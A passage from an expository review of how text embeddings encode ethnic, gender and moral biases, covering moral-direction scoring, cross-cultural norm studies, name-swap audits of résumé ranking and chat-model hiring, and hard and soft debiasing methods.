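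The gap is wider for ethnic groups. Thirty-one of the 32 studies deal with gender, nine with race, five with ethnicity and four with religion. Even the count of nine overstates the evidence outside English, because it includes XWEAT. Puttick and colleagues also found that researchers use "race", "ethnicity", "migration" and "cultural differences" without making clear whether the terms differ in meaning, so it is hard to tell which groups they have tested. European Union law separately prohibits discrimination against members of national minorities, but the review's table of bias types has no entry for them. Hardly any of the studies consider people who belong to more than one disadvantaged group.

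## How embeddings encode moral and social norms

Embeddings also encode which conduct writers approve of. Researchers can score an action by how close its vector is to those of words expressing approval or disapproval, much as WEAT scores a name by its closeness to pleasant words. If most of the training text comes from one society, people using these scores may mistake that society's norms for universal ones.

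### Comparing a question with two answers

Jentzsch, Schramowski and colleagues (2019), in *The Moral Choice Machine*, turned each action into a question, such as "Should I kill people?". They then computed sentence embeddings for the question and for two opposite answers, "Yes, I should" and "No, I should not". The score is the difference between two cosine similarities:

$$\text{score}(q)=\cos(\text{yes},q)-\cos(\text{no},q)$$

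Here *q* is the vector of the question. A positive score means the question lies closer to the yes answer. The researchers averaged the scores over ten wordings, including "Is it okay to …?" and "Is it polite to …?". The vectors came from the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model trained on forums, question-answering sites, news and Wikipedia.

The same subtraction works for any two answers. The question "What is good behaviour?" has a cosine of 0.29 with "Love your parents" and 0.10 with "Rob a bank", so the score is 0.19 in favour of the first. Cosines are only comparable within one question. For example, "What to put in the toaster?" has a cosine of 0.39 with "my hamster", which is higher than the 0.29 for "Love your parents".

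With the yes and no answers, "smile" scored 0.348, "hug" 0.233, "murder" −0.515 and "harm" −0.730. Fifty verbs with positive associations averaged −0.007 and fifty with negative associations averaged −0.369, which puts the dividing line between good and bad at about −0.2 rather than zero. "Damage" (−0.664) and "rot" (−0.551) scored lower than "murder", so the score seems to reflect how unpleasant a word is as well as how wrong the action is.

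Jentzsch and colleagues report a correlation of 0.73 between their scores and WEAT-style associations of the same verbs in word2vec, rather than between their scores and human judgements. They had also chosen the verbs with the most extreme associations, which makes a high correlation more likely.

In a longer paper with the same main title, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2020) trained the encoder further on text from different periods and sources. After training on news from 1987 and 1996–97, marrying and becoming a good parent were among the actions with the most positive scores. With news from 2008–09, both ranked lower, while going to work and to school ranked higher. When the text was a collection of religious books and national constitutions, going to church ranked 11th. These shifts are hard to interpret, because the scores changed even for actions that the new text never mentioned.

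### The moral direction

The group next moved to BERT. Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2019), in *BERT has a Moral Compass*, reported that the question-and-answer score became more accurate with it. Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, then replaced the two answers with a single *moral direction*, a line through the embedding space that runs from disapproved to approved conduct. They found it in three steps:

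1. Choose verbs for good, neutral and bad actions, such as "love", "help", "lie" and "steal".
2. Put each verb into several questions, such as "Should I lie?", and average the sentence vectors from Sentence-BERT.
3. Apply principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. Call this direction *m* and give it length 1.

The score of any phrase with vector *u* is then a dot product:

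$$\text{score}(u)=u\cdot m$$

To keep the scores between −1 and 1, the researchers divided them by the largest absolute score, which belonged to "kill people". Suppose vectors had only two entries, with *m* = (0.8, 0.6) and *u* = (−1, 0.5). The raw score would be −0.8 + 0.3 = −0.5. If "kill people" had a raw score of −2, the final score would be −0.25.

Principal component analysis, which uses no information about morality, found a moral direction because the researchers had picked verbs that differ mainly in how much people approve of them. The direction accounted for 25.64% of the variation between these verbs' vectors. With randomly chosen verbs, the figure averaged 14.73%, and the scores correlated moderately with human ratings or not at all.

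For the human ratings, 29 students and 234 online workers from various countries answered 117 yes-or-no questions. The moral direction correlated at 0.78 with the students' answers and at 0.79 with the online workers'. The table shows some of the scores, where 1 means everyone said yes and −1 means everyone said no.

| Action | Moral direction | Students | Online workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing people | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
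| Killing time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Stealing money | −0.7 | −1.0 | −0.6 |
| Helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Helping a thief | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Eating meat | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Having a gun to defend myself | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0.0 |

The direction separates killing people from killing time, which a score for the verb "kill" alone could not do. It does worse on ordinary good conduct, such as helping old people. The two groups of people disagree about meat and guns, so no single score could match both.

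Schramowski and colleagues also used the direction to filter GPT-2's candidate next words, removing those that would make the text score below a threshold. On prompts that already leaned towards toxic text, a filter with a threshold of zero reduced the chance of at least one toxic continuation from 71% to 31%. But a filter like this inherits the direction's mistakes, so it might also steer GPT-2 away from harmless sentences about eating meat.

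### Phrasing and negation

Small changes in wording can reverse a moral score. In the 2020 version of *The Moral Choice Machine*, "harm people" scored −0.058, among the most negative scores on that paper's scale. "Harm good people" scored −0.035, and "harm good, nice, friendly, positive, lovely, sweet and funny people" scored 0.0191 because the pleasant adjectives outweighed the verb. Eating animal products also scored lower than killing people.

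The moral direction seems to handle context better. Schramowski and colleagues tested it on 966 pairs of statements, such as shooting at a paper target and shooting at a person, and it scored the acceptable statement higher in 84.16% of them, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Many of the pairs differ by only a word or two, though, so one unpleasant word may often determine which statement scores higher.

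Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues (2022), in *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*, found that the moral direction still relies heavily on single words. They scored film subtitles with single-language models and with XLM-R, a multilingual model. In XLM-R, "Traitors like you!" scored 0.72, probably because "like you" usually expresses affection. The German "Pures Gift" ("pure poison") scored 0.65, perhaps because "Gift" looks like the English word, and "Ich erwürg dich!" ("I'll strangle you!") scored 0.90 for no obvious reason. The researchers examined the sentence pairs whose scores differed most, so these examples don't show how common such errors are.

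Negation also causes problems. When Hämmerl and colleagues scored questionnaire statements, they removed "not" and "never" and reversed the sign of the score. They also reworded other statements that got a negative score where they expected agreement. These changes made the results more coherent, but this approach also lets researchers adjust the wording until the scores look right.

### Common or approved?

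Text records what people do as well as what they think people should do, and an embedding can mix the two. *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models* (Ramezani and Xu, 2023) gives the example that if English text often mentions political violence together with certain countries, a model might treat it as acceptable there, whatever people in those countries think.

BERT's word predictions suggest a similar confusion. Schramowski and colleagues had BERT fill the gap in sentences of the form "Stealing is a ___ behaviour". Its top prediction for most neutral and positive actions was "common", which they left out of their results as too general. With "common" excluded, its top prediction for "harming" was "natural".

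Jentzsch and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that people, too, base moral norms largely on what they perceive as common. This may explain how commonness and approval became mixed in the text, but it doesn't make the scores a reliable guide to approval, since people can regard bribery as both normal and wrong. Still, frequency alone clearly doesn't produce a good score, because murder and theft appear constantly in news and fiction and still get strongly negative scores.

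### The moral direction in five languages

BERT's training text came mainly from English books and the English Wikipedia, so Schramowski and colleagues caution that its scores may mostly reflect English-speaking cultures. Hämmerl and colleagues tested whether models for other languages encode different norms. They translated the verbs and questions into Arabic, Czech, German and Chinese, and looked for a moral direction in each language.

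Averaging XLM-R's token vectors didn't work, and the correlations with human ratings were between −0.30 and 0.10. The method worked only after the researchers trained the models further on labelled sentence pairs to produce better sentence embeddings. The table shows the correlations after this training.

| | English | German | Chinese | Arabic | Czech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R (one model for all five) | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
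| A separate model for each language | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

All ten figures use the same ratings, which Schramowski and colleagues had collected from English-speaking online workers. The 0.77 for Arabic therefore shows that the Arabic vectors match the judgments of English speakers fairly well, but not whether they match those of Arabic speakers. The extra training data for the other four languages was also translated from English, which may have made the models more alike.

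Hämmerl and colleagues then compared the scores across languages. Between the separate models and XLM-R, the correlation with the English scores rose from 0.89 to 0.95 for German and from 0.91 to 0.94 for Chinese, stayed at 0.86 for Arabic, and fell from 0.92 to 0.90 for Czech. The increases could mean that English influences the other languages in a shared model, but the Arabic and Czech results don't support this. Scores agreed much more across languages in an existing version of XLM-R trained to give a sentence and its translation similar vectors. That kind of training is useful for search across languages, but it can erase differences in norms.

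Most of the test phrases describe actions whose morality few people anywhere would dispute. To look for cultural differences, Hämmerl and colleagues used the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which measures how much weight people give to care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. They compared the models' scores with surveys from Germany, the Czech Republic, the United States and China. The models' scores differed between languages, but no model reproduced the average human pattern. The surveys are an imperfect standard because the respondents were mostly highly educated and left-leaning. In the three Western countries, individuals also differed from one another more than the national averages did.

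### Moral norms in 55 countries

Ramezani and Xu computed moral scores with the same Sentence-BERT model and moral direction as Schramowski and colleagues. They compared the scores with the World Values Survey, in which people in 55 countries rated how justifiable 19 kinds of conduct are, including divorce, bribery and the death penalty. When the phrases named no country, the scores correlated at 0.79 with the English speakers' ratings but at only 0.21 with the World Values Survey. The correlation with a Pew Research Center survey of 40 countries was close to zero (−0.04).

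Part of this drop is unavoidable because a phrase such as "getting a divorce" has one score, which can't match the different views of 55 countries. The survey topics are also more controversial than the English speakers' list, which includes statements such as "You should not kill people".

The researchers therefore added country names, as in "getting a divorce in" followed by the country. The vectors did capture some of the disagreement between countries. Topics on which countries differed widely in the World Values Survey also tended to have more varied scores from the vectors (r = 0.62), but this correlation is based on 19 topics, and the correlation with the Pew survey was not significant.

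However, adding the names didn't give each country its own norms. The scores made sex before marriage look less acceptable in rich Western countries than the survey did, and more acceptable in the other countries. This understated the real gap between the two groups, as one would expect if similar norms were applied to both. Ramezani and Xu can't tell whether the training text lacks information about other countries' norms or describes them from an English-speaking outsider's point of view.

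Sentence-BERT dates from 2019 and XLM-R from 2020, so newer embedding models may do better or worse.

### Norms in predicted words and generated answers

Researchers can also measure the norms in a language model from the words it predicts, and the results can differ from those for vectors. Ramezani and Xu compared the probabilities that GPT-3 gave to endings such as "always justifiable" and "never justifiable" after a prompt naming a country and a topic. These scores correlated at 0.41 with the World Values Survey. When they changed the wording to "People in [country] believe", that correlation fell to 0.08, but the correlation with the Pew survey hardly changed. Across the models they tested, accuracy was higher for rich Western countries than for others.

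Training GPT-2 on survey answers raised its correlation with the World Values Survey from 0.27 to 0.83 on combinations of country and topic that it hadn't seen. The correlation was 0.76 for entirely new countries and 0.51 for new topics. But the training also lowered the model's correlation with the English speakers' ratings from 0.80 to 0.71.

*Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (2024) reports that multilingual models' scores on six moral foundations vary with the language and the model, and concludes that the models don't reproduce English norms in every language. But a model's answers can differ between Hindi and English without its Hindi answers resembling Hindi speakers' views. *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024) compared models' answers with people's on the Moral Machine dilemmas, which ask whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. The models' answers varied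 between languages and sometimes differed strongly from people's.

### Cultural dimensions

Sociologists use a similar method to study how a society classifies things. In the 2018 preprint of *The Geometry of Culture*, Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2018) build a *cultural dimension* from pairs of opposites, such as "rich" and "poor" or "affluence" and "poverty":

$$d=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(p_1,p_2)\in P}(p_1-p_2)$$

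*P* is the set of word pairs, and each pair contributes the difference between its two word vectors. The cosine between a word's vector and *d* shows where the word falls on the dimension. The researcher specifies both ends of this dimension in advance, whereas a moral direction comes from the main variation among a set of verbs.

To check the method, Kozlowski and colleagues asked 398 people in the United States to rate 59 items, including foods, sports, occupations and first names, on scales for gender, class and race. The table shows how well the ratings correlated with the embeddings.

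| Embedding | Gender | Race (Black–white) |
|---|---|---|
| word2vec, Google News | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| GloVe, Common Crawl | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| fastText, Wikipedia | 0.87 | 0.49 |
| word2vec, Google Books | 0.78 | 0.17 |

The correlations for class were between 0.40 and 0.60. Those for race varied most between embeddings, and the 0.70 for Google News may be largely due to the first names, which the researchers had selected as strongly typical of Black or white Americans. For pairs of items that people rated differently on race, the embedding correctly ordered 100% of the first-name pairs but only 51.8% of the clothing pairs, which is close to chance.

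A dimension also reflects false beliefs. Survey respondents and the Google News embedding both place techno towards the white end, although music historians trace the genre to African American artists in 1980s Detroit.

In the journal version, Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2019) used the method to study class in American books from each decade of the 20th century. They built dimensions for affluence, employment, status, education and cultivated taste, and for morality and gender. The angle between two dimensions shows how closely writers link them, with a right angle meaning no link. Morality clustered with education and cultivated taste, which suggests that writers associated being educated and refined with being good. The links between dimensions stayed largely stable over the century, with the main exception that education became closely tied to affluence. The particular words that marked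 high or low class kept changing.

### Gender in tweets from 99 countries

If embeddings reflect a society's norms, those trained on text from different countries should differ in ways that match other evidence about the countries. Friedman, Schmer-Galunder and colleagues (2019), in *Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps*, tested this for gender. The researchers trained a separate word2vec embedding for each of 99 countries, using English tweets from 2018, and measured how far a list of words *W* leaned towards female words:

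$$\text{bias}(W)=\text{mean}_{w\in W}\left(w\cdot\frac{f-m}{\lVert f-m\rVert}\right)$$

Here *f* and *m* are the average vectors of female and male words. They compared these scores with the World Economic Forum's figures on gender gaps. Words about government, such as "parliament" and "minister", leaned more female in countries where women had more political power, and this accounted for 28% of the variation between countries (R² = 0.28). None of four randomly drawn word lists accounted for more than 9% of the variation in any of the gender gaps.

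The evidence is weaker than it looks. Friedman and colleagues compared nine sets of words with 18 statistics, so some fairly strong links could arise by chance. They also used a fifth of the countries to narrow each word list, then included those countries in the final test. In countries where few people tweet in English, the tweets may come from an unusual minority. The amount of text also varied, from 98,000 tweets for Mauritius to a cap of 10 million for the largest countries.

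The link with government words may also have nothing to do with norms. Where more ministers are women, people will write "she" near "minister" more often, whether or not they approve of women holding office.

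## Whether skewed vectors lead to unequal search and hiring results

When recruitment software ranks résumés by their cosine similarity to a job description, an applicant's name can change the résumé's vector and therefore its rank. Researchers can test this by changing the name and ranking the résumés again. The best evidence comes from hiring, and it is less clear how much names matter in ordinary web search.

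### The same résumés under different names

In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) used 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations, including accountants, designers and secondary school teachers. They put a name at the top of each résumé, always with the surname Williams, which Black and white Americans are about equally likely to have. They used 20 first names for each of four groups: Black men, Black women, white men and white women.

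They tested three embedding models built on the language model Mistral-7B: E5-mistral-7b-instruct, GritLM-7B and SFR-Embedding-Mistral. For each job description, they took the top 10% of the named résumés and used a chi-square test to check whether the groups appeared equally often. Three models and nine occupations give 27 tests for each pair of groups, based on more than three million comparisons between résumés and job descriptions. The table shows the share of tests with a significant result in each direction.

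| Groups compared | First group favoured | Second group favoured | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White and Black names | 85.1% | 8.6% | 6.3% |
| Men's and women's names | 51.9% | 11.1% | 37.0% |
| White men and white women | 18.5% | 25.9% | 55.6% |
| White women and Black women | 48.1% | 25.9% | 26.0% |
| Black women and Black men | 66.7% | 14.8% | 18.5% |
| White men and Black men | 100% | 0% | 0% |

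Black men's names did worse than white men's in every test. Black names as a group did better only in E5, for managers and teachers. Those occupations don't have the largest shares of Black workers, so Wilson and Caliskan conclude that the models treat white and male names as a general default instead of matching names to the jobs those groups usually hold.

The 85.1% is a share of significance tests, not the share of comparisons that the white applicant won, and a test can be significant even if the gap is small. The p-values are also too low, because the chi-square test treats every copy of a résumé as a separate applicant. For example, combining 20 teachers' résumés with 80 names produced 1,600 documents, and the 160 in the top 10% could be copies of just a few résumés. The 27 tests aren't independent of each other, since they reuse the same names and SFR is a further-trained version of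 E5. Even so, a result that points the same way in all nine occupations and all three models, as it does for Black and white men, is hard to attribute to chance in the choice of résumés.

#### Name frequency and résumé length

The choice of names is a bigger problem. To reflect the US population, Wilson and Caliskan chose white names that were about 5.5 times as frequent as the Black men's names in a large collection of web text. When they repeated the tests with white names as frequent as the Black ones, the result reversed. Black names did better in 51.9% of tests and white names in 22.2%.

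The first set of names better predicts what would happen to real applicants, because white Americans tend to have names that are more common in text. The second set is a better test of whether the models respond to ethnicity itself, and its results do not support a general preference for white names. However, the names in the second set are only roughly matched for frequency, because the counts for names such as "Virginia" and "Kenya" include mentions of the places.

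Wilson and Caliskan also tested résumés cut down to a name and a job title. The share of race tests that found a significant difference rose slightly, from 93.7% to 96.2%, but the direction became less consistent, with white names favoured in 62.9% of tests and Black names in 33.3%. For gender, the share of significant tests rose by 22.2 percentage points, entirely because more tests favoured women. A name has more influence in a short document, but not always in the same direction as in a long one.

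### Commercial embedding models

In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment on four embedding models, two from OpenAI and one each from Cohere and Mistral. They used 1,700 résumés, 154 job postings and 100 first names for each of the same four groups.

All four models produced uneven shortlists, but they favoured different groups. With Cohere's model, white women were the largest group in the top 10% of résumés 48% of the time, and Black men 4% of the time. With Mistral's model, white men were the largest group 73% of the time and white women 5%.

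Seshadri and colleagues found a statistically significant difference in an average of 3.7% of individual job postings, but in 30.7% of occupations when they pooled the postings for each one. They attribute the increase to the larger samples, in which the test detects the same gap more easily. Wilson and Caliskan's 85.1% also depends on sample size, so it can't be compared with either figure.

Seshadri and colleagues therefore added a measure called *exclusion*, the share of the top *n* résumés that drop out when the name changes. If two of the top five drop out, exclusion is 40%. Across the four models, changing the gender or race of the name removed an average of 46% of the top five.

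Most of these removals probably don't reflect discrimination, because swapping one white woman's name for another's removed résumés about as often as swapping a white name for a Black one. In Mistral's model, replacing the line breaks with spaces removed 73% of the top five. The rankings are sensitive to many small edits, including a change of name.

The direction of the changes is better evidence of an ethnic effect. In every model except Mistral's, changing a white name to a Black one removed more résumés than the reverse. The researchers then added clubs, awards and volunteering that matched the applicant's supposed identity. These additions raised exclusion by a further 16 percentage points for changes from white to Black, but by only 3 points for the reverse. A language model wrote them, so some of the gap could come from activities less relevant to the job.

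These four models date from 2023 and 2024. Two later studies, both by people at staffing companies, examine newer methods of auditing job-matching embeddings, but neither compares résumé rankings under different ethnic names. *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (Yadav, 2026) measures gender bias in biographies and stereotypes in short sentences. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) varies sex, age, residence, language and disability.

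### Does an association score predict unequal results?

The names from Bertrand and Mullainathan's hiring experiment have high WEAT scores in GloVe, but those scores don't necessarily predict how a hiring system will behave. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, a 2021 study by Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, tested whether WEAT scores predict bias in systems that use the embeddings.

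The researchers trained word2vec and fastText embeddings, then made them more or less biased either by removing stereotypical or anti-stereotypical sentences from the training text or by moving chosen word vectors together or apart after training. For each version, they calculated WEAT and trained a system that used the vectors for either coreference resolution (identifying whom a pronoun refers to) or hate speech detection. They measured each system's bias as the gap between groups in precision (the share of its positive answers that are right) and in recall (the share of true cases it finds).

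WEAT scores did not reliably predict the size of the gap. In most conditions the two were uncorrelated, and in some the correlation was negative. The clearest exception was coreference with word2vec, where the correlation was moderate and positive. The same task showed no correlation with fastText.

The English experiments covered only gender. The closest thing to an ethnic test was in Spanish, where the researchers used WEAT to compare names associated with migrants and non-migrants, then checked how well a system detected hate speech against migrants. They found no overall relationship between the WEAT score and detection performance. However, the names came from a study of which first names sound upper or lower class, so the score may have measured class more than migration.

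#### Matching the words to the task

Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, suspected that the two kinds of measure had been testing different biases. One of the WEAT lists, for example, pairs men with maths and women with the arts, while the coreference task involves occupations such as doctor and secretary. They repeated the English experiments with 45 versions of each embedding and also ran WEAT on words from the coreference task's test data.

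| Task and type of bias | WEAT with its usual words | WEAT with words from the task |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference, gender | −0.22 to 0.11 | 0.83 to 0.91 |
| Hate speech, gender | −0.25 to 0.24 | −0.14 to 0.33 |
| Hate speech, race | −0.17 to 0.08 | −0.23 to 0.24 |

The table gives the range of rank correlations between WEAT and the gaps in precision, recall and overall performance. Matching the words turned almost no correlation into a very strong one for gender in coreference, but made little difference for race in hate speech detection, where none of the correlations was significant.

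The strong result is limited because Katô and Miyao raised and lowered the embeddings' bias using an expanded list of the task words they then tested with WEAT. It shows that moving those words changes both measures, but not that WEAT can predict which of two ordinary embeddings will cause more bias. A WEAT score of zero also didn't guarantee fairness, as the coreference system still performed about 0.1 better on stereotypical sentences, on a scale from 0 to 1.

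The racial test was also noisy because the researchers used a program to label tweets as white-sounding or African-American-sounding, and Deas and colleagues found that this kind of labelling is often wrong. Such errors could hide a real link, but there is currently no good evidence that WEAT's ethnic scores predict unequal treatment in a task.

#### Why the link can fail

The arithmetic of ranking explains part of the problem. Let *r* be the vector of a résumé with one name, *r′* the vector of the same résumé with another name, and *j* the vector of the job description, all with length 1. The change in the résumé's score is then

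$$\cos(r',j)-\cos(r,j)=(r'-r)\cdot j$$

When a name changes a résumé's vector, only the part of the change that points along the job vector affects the score. A name could therefore move a résumé away from "love" and towards "filth" without affecting its rank, if that movement is at right angles to the job vector, while a name with pleasant associations could lower the score by moving the résumé away from "engineer".

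The effect on the shortlist also depends on the other applicants' scores. If three résumés score 0.712, 0.711 and 0.710, a loss of 0.003 moves the first to last place. If they score 0.75, 0.71 and 0.67, the same loss leaves the order unchanged. Scores in real systems can be close together. In Wilson and Caliskan's models, résumés from the right occupation scored only 0.044 higher on average than résumés from the wrong one.

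Later training can further weaken the link between skewed vectors and unequal results. A system trained on top of an embedding learns how much weight to give each direction, which may cancel a skew or amplify it. The training data for the task can also add bias. *ConFit v2* (2025), a study of résumé matching, used training data in which men had written 72% of the résumés. Putting gender information back into that data widened the gender gap in the rankings by about 10%.

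The method of later training may matter too, although its effect is hard to measure. Yadav found that men's and women's biographies in the same profession had an average similarity of 0.776 in a multilingual E5 model and 0.599 in a version trained to imitate the original model's output. The lower similarity seems to show much more gender bias, but the difference between the models was unstable and sometimes reversed after Yadav subtracted the average vector or removed the directions of greatest variation.

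Evidence from language models is also mixed. *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (2022) compared 19 models and found that the correlation between bias in a model and bias in its task results depended on the group, the quality of the test data and whether both measures tested the same kind of bias. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) reports that earlier studies found weaker links when developers trained a model further for a task, and stronger links when they only prompted it. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) also found that bias can carry over from a model into prompted tasks when researchers use matching measures for the model and the tasks.

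### Audits of chat models

Several audits from 2026 test chat models' judgments of applicants rather than the models' vectors, and the results often go in the opposite direction to Wilson and Caliskan's.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models pairs of profiles that were identical except for the name and asked whether to call each applicant back. They tested each model on 24,024 pairs for 6,006 real job postings. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, recommended calling back only the white applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443, so its callback rate was 2.12 percentage points higher for white applicants. A large field experiment with US employers had found a gap of 1.6 points.

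None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and seven of these results remained significant after correction for the number of models. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training reversed the bias, but their sample has only one model from 2023, which is too few to establish how typical the earlier pattern was.

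In Petter Törnberg's *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, 19 models gave about four million responses to yes-or-no questions about people described in short biographies. All 19 rated people with Black or Arab names as more hireable than people with white names, but 18 also rated people with Black names as more aggressive and less self-disciplined. Most of these differences were small, and only 116 of the 2,964 combinations of model, group and question showed a significant difference after correction, though the direction of the differences was very similar across models.

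Dialect had a much larger effect. When the same self-introduction was in African American English instead of standard English, the share of "yes" answers on hireability fell by 31 percentage points on average, and all 19 models rated it lower. An audit that only swaps names would miss this dialect effect. Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected bias based on names, which auditors check most often, and left other biases in place.

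In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) stated each candidate's race outright and varied the wording of the job advertisement. Some advertisements welcomed applicants from underrepresented groups, while others asked for "seamless cultural fit" and a "polished professional style". Six small models rated how well the job suited the candidate, from 1 to 10.

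| Candidate | Inclusive wording | "Cultural fit" wording | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 | −1.00 |
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 | −2.20 |
| Asian American | 8.26 | 6.69 | −1.57 |
| Hispanic | 8.38 | 6.41 | −1.97 |

White candidates had the lowest average score with both kinds of wording, so the main effect of the exclusionary wording was to remove the other groups' lead. Kitahara and Yamaguchi instead describe the larger drops among candidates who aren't white as a penalty.

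They also ran WEAT on two current embedding models, Gemma-embedding and Qwen3-embedding. Advertisements with words such as "competitive" and "decisive" were closer to male words than those with words such as "supportive" were (*d* = 1.01 to 1.45). This test can't show whether ethnic associations in a model's vectors predict its decisions, because it covered only gender and the embedding models were not the ones that rated the candidates.

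Chat models don't all favour minority applicants. According to Kitahara and Yamaguchi's summary, *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024) found lower scores for Black men and higher ones for Black women in an audit using about 361,000 randomised résumés. Results vary with the model, the task and how researchers signal ethnicity. Training a chat model to give fairer answers doesn't change a separate embedding model, so a company that uses embeddings to choose whom to interview can't rely on a reassuring audit of a chat model, even if the same developer made both.

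### What a fair audit would measure

An audit of an embedding-based ranking should test the whole system as employers use it, with the same résumé format, job descriptions and shortlist length. Yashwant and colleagues propose nine measures for this. Six of them cover the main questions:

| Measure | What the auditor calculates |
|---|---|
| Score shift | Average change in cosine similarity when only the group signal changes |
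| Rank change | Average number of places a résumé moves |
| Retention | Share of shortlisted résumés that stay on the shortlist after the change |
| Selection ratio | One group's selection rate divided by that of the comparison group |
| Equal opportunity gap | Difference between groups in the share of *qualified* applicants shortlisted |
| Recall | Share of all qualified applicants who reach the shortlist |

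In the United States, a selection ratio below 0.8 counts as initial evidence of discrimination under the "four-fifths rule". If a system shortlists 10 of 100 résumés with white names and 7 of the same 100 with Black names, the ratio is 0.7. When many applicants have similar scores, such a gap can exist even if scores shift only slightly. In Yashwant and colleagues' trial, score shifts and retention were acceptable for every group signal, but rank changes were borderline.

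Auditors should compare every name swap between groups with swaps within a group, such as replacing one Black man's name with another's. Without this baseline, they can't separate ethnic bias from the general instability that Seshadri and colleagues found. They should test names both at their natural frequencies and with frequencies matched, since the two tests can give opposite results. Dialect, schools and activities need separate tests, because removing names from résumés would leave those signals in place.

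The auditor also has to count applicants correctly, or a tiny difference can look statistically significant. Yadav shows that a test on as many as 290 million pairs of biographies gave a p-value near zero for a difference of only 0.0046, because each biography appeared in thousands of pairs. Yadav instead calculated one score for each of 28 professions and compared models on those scores.

A system may pass every test of equal treatment even if it can't distinguish good applicants from bad ones. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, audited eight AI platforms and found that several of the seemingly less biased ones failed to separate relevant from irrelevant experience. An audit should therefore include résumés from the wrong occupation and check that they rank lower than relevant ones.

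Finally, a skewed shortlist affects who gets interviewed only if recruiters follow it. Kitahara and Yamaguchi cite an experiment in which 528 people screened résumés alongside a simulated AI that favoured some racial groups. Participants followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time, so leaving the final choice to a recruiter may do little to correct a skewed ranking.

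## Removing ethnic information from finished vectors

A company that uses someone else's embedding usually can't retrain it, and may not know what text it was trained on, but it can change the vectors. *Debiasing* methods estimate which part of each vector carries an attribute such as gender or ethnicity, and remove that part. Researchers designed most of these methods for gender bias, and there is much less evidence on ethnicity.

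### Hard and soft debiasing

The best-known method is *hard debiasing*, which Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, developed on word2vec vectors trained on Google News. All vectors start with length 1, and the method has three steps:

1. **Find the bias subspace.** List sets of words that differ mainly in the attribute, such as "she" and "he". Subtract each set's average vector from the vectors of its words, and use principal component analysis to find the directions in which the results vary most. Call these directions b₁ to b_k. For ten gender pairs, a single direction captured most of the variation.
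2. **Neutralise.** Take every word that ought to be neutral, such as "nurse", subtract the part of its vector that lies in the subspace, and scale the rest back to length 1:

$$w_B=\sum_{i=1}^{k}(w\cdot b_i)\,b_i,\qquad w'=\frac{w-w_B}{\lVert w-w_B\rVert}$$

3. **Equalise.** Give the group words in each set the same vector outside the subspace, and balance them around zero inside it. If μ is the set's average vector and μ_B is the part of μ in the subspace, then

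$$w'=\nu+\sqrt{1-\lVert\nu\rVert^2}\;\frac{w_B-\mu_B}{\lVert w_B-\mu_B\rVert},\qquad \nu=\mu-\mu_B$$

Suppose vectors have two entries and the first is the bias direction. Neutralising turns (0.6, 0.8) into (0, 0.8), and scaling makes it (0, 1). If two group words have the vectors (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1), their average is (0.4, 0.8), and removing its bias component gives ν = (0, 0.8). The equalised vectors are then (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, 0.8). Every neutral word is now equally close to both group words.

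Equalising also removes differences that people may want to keep. Bolukbasi and colleagues give the example of "to grandfather a regulation", where "grandmother" can't replace "grandfather". The problem is worse for ethnic terms, because "black" and "white" are used as colours far more often than "grandfather" is used as a verb. Deciding which words should be neutral is also harder. "Professor" clearly should be, but "Mandarin" and "gospel" have legitimate links to particular groups.

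*Soft debiasing* is a compromise. It looks for a matrix *A* that changes all the vectors a little, by minimising

$$\lVert (AW)^{\top}(AW)-W^{\top}W\rVert_F^2+\lambda\,\lVert (AN)^{\top}(AB)\rVert_F^2$$

where *W* holds all the word vectors, *N* the neutral ones and *B* the bias directions. The first term penalises changes to the dot products between words, and the second penalises any remaining overlap between neutral words and the bias directions. A larger λ puts more weight on removing bias.

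### Several ethnic groups at once

Gender debiasing usually works with pairs of words, but a society may have many ethnic groups. Manzini, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police*, extended the method by replacing the pairs with sets that have one word per group, such as "black", "caucasian" and "asian". The rest of the procedure stays the same. With three groups, the differences between the word vectors in a set and their average lie in a plane, so a single direction generally can't capture them all. The directions are also harder to interpret, because they no longer run from one group to another.

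Manzini and colleagues trained word2vec on about 56 million sentences by Reddit users from the United States. To measure bias, they introduced the *mean average cosine similarity* (MAC):

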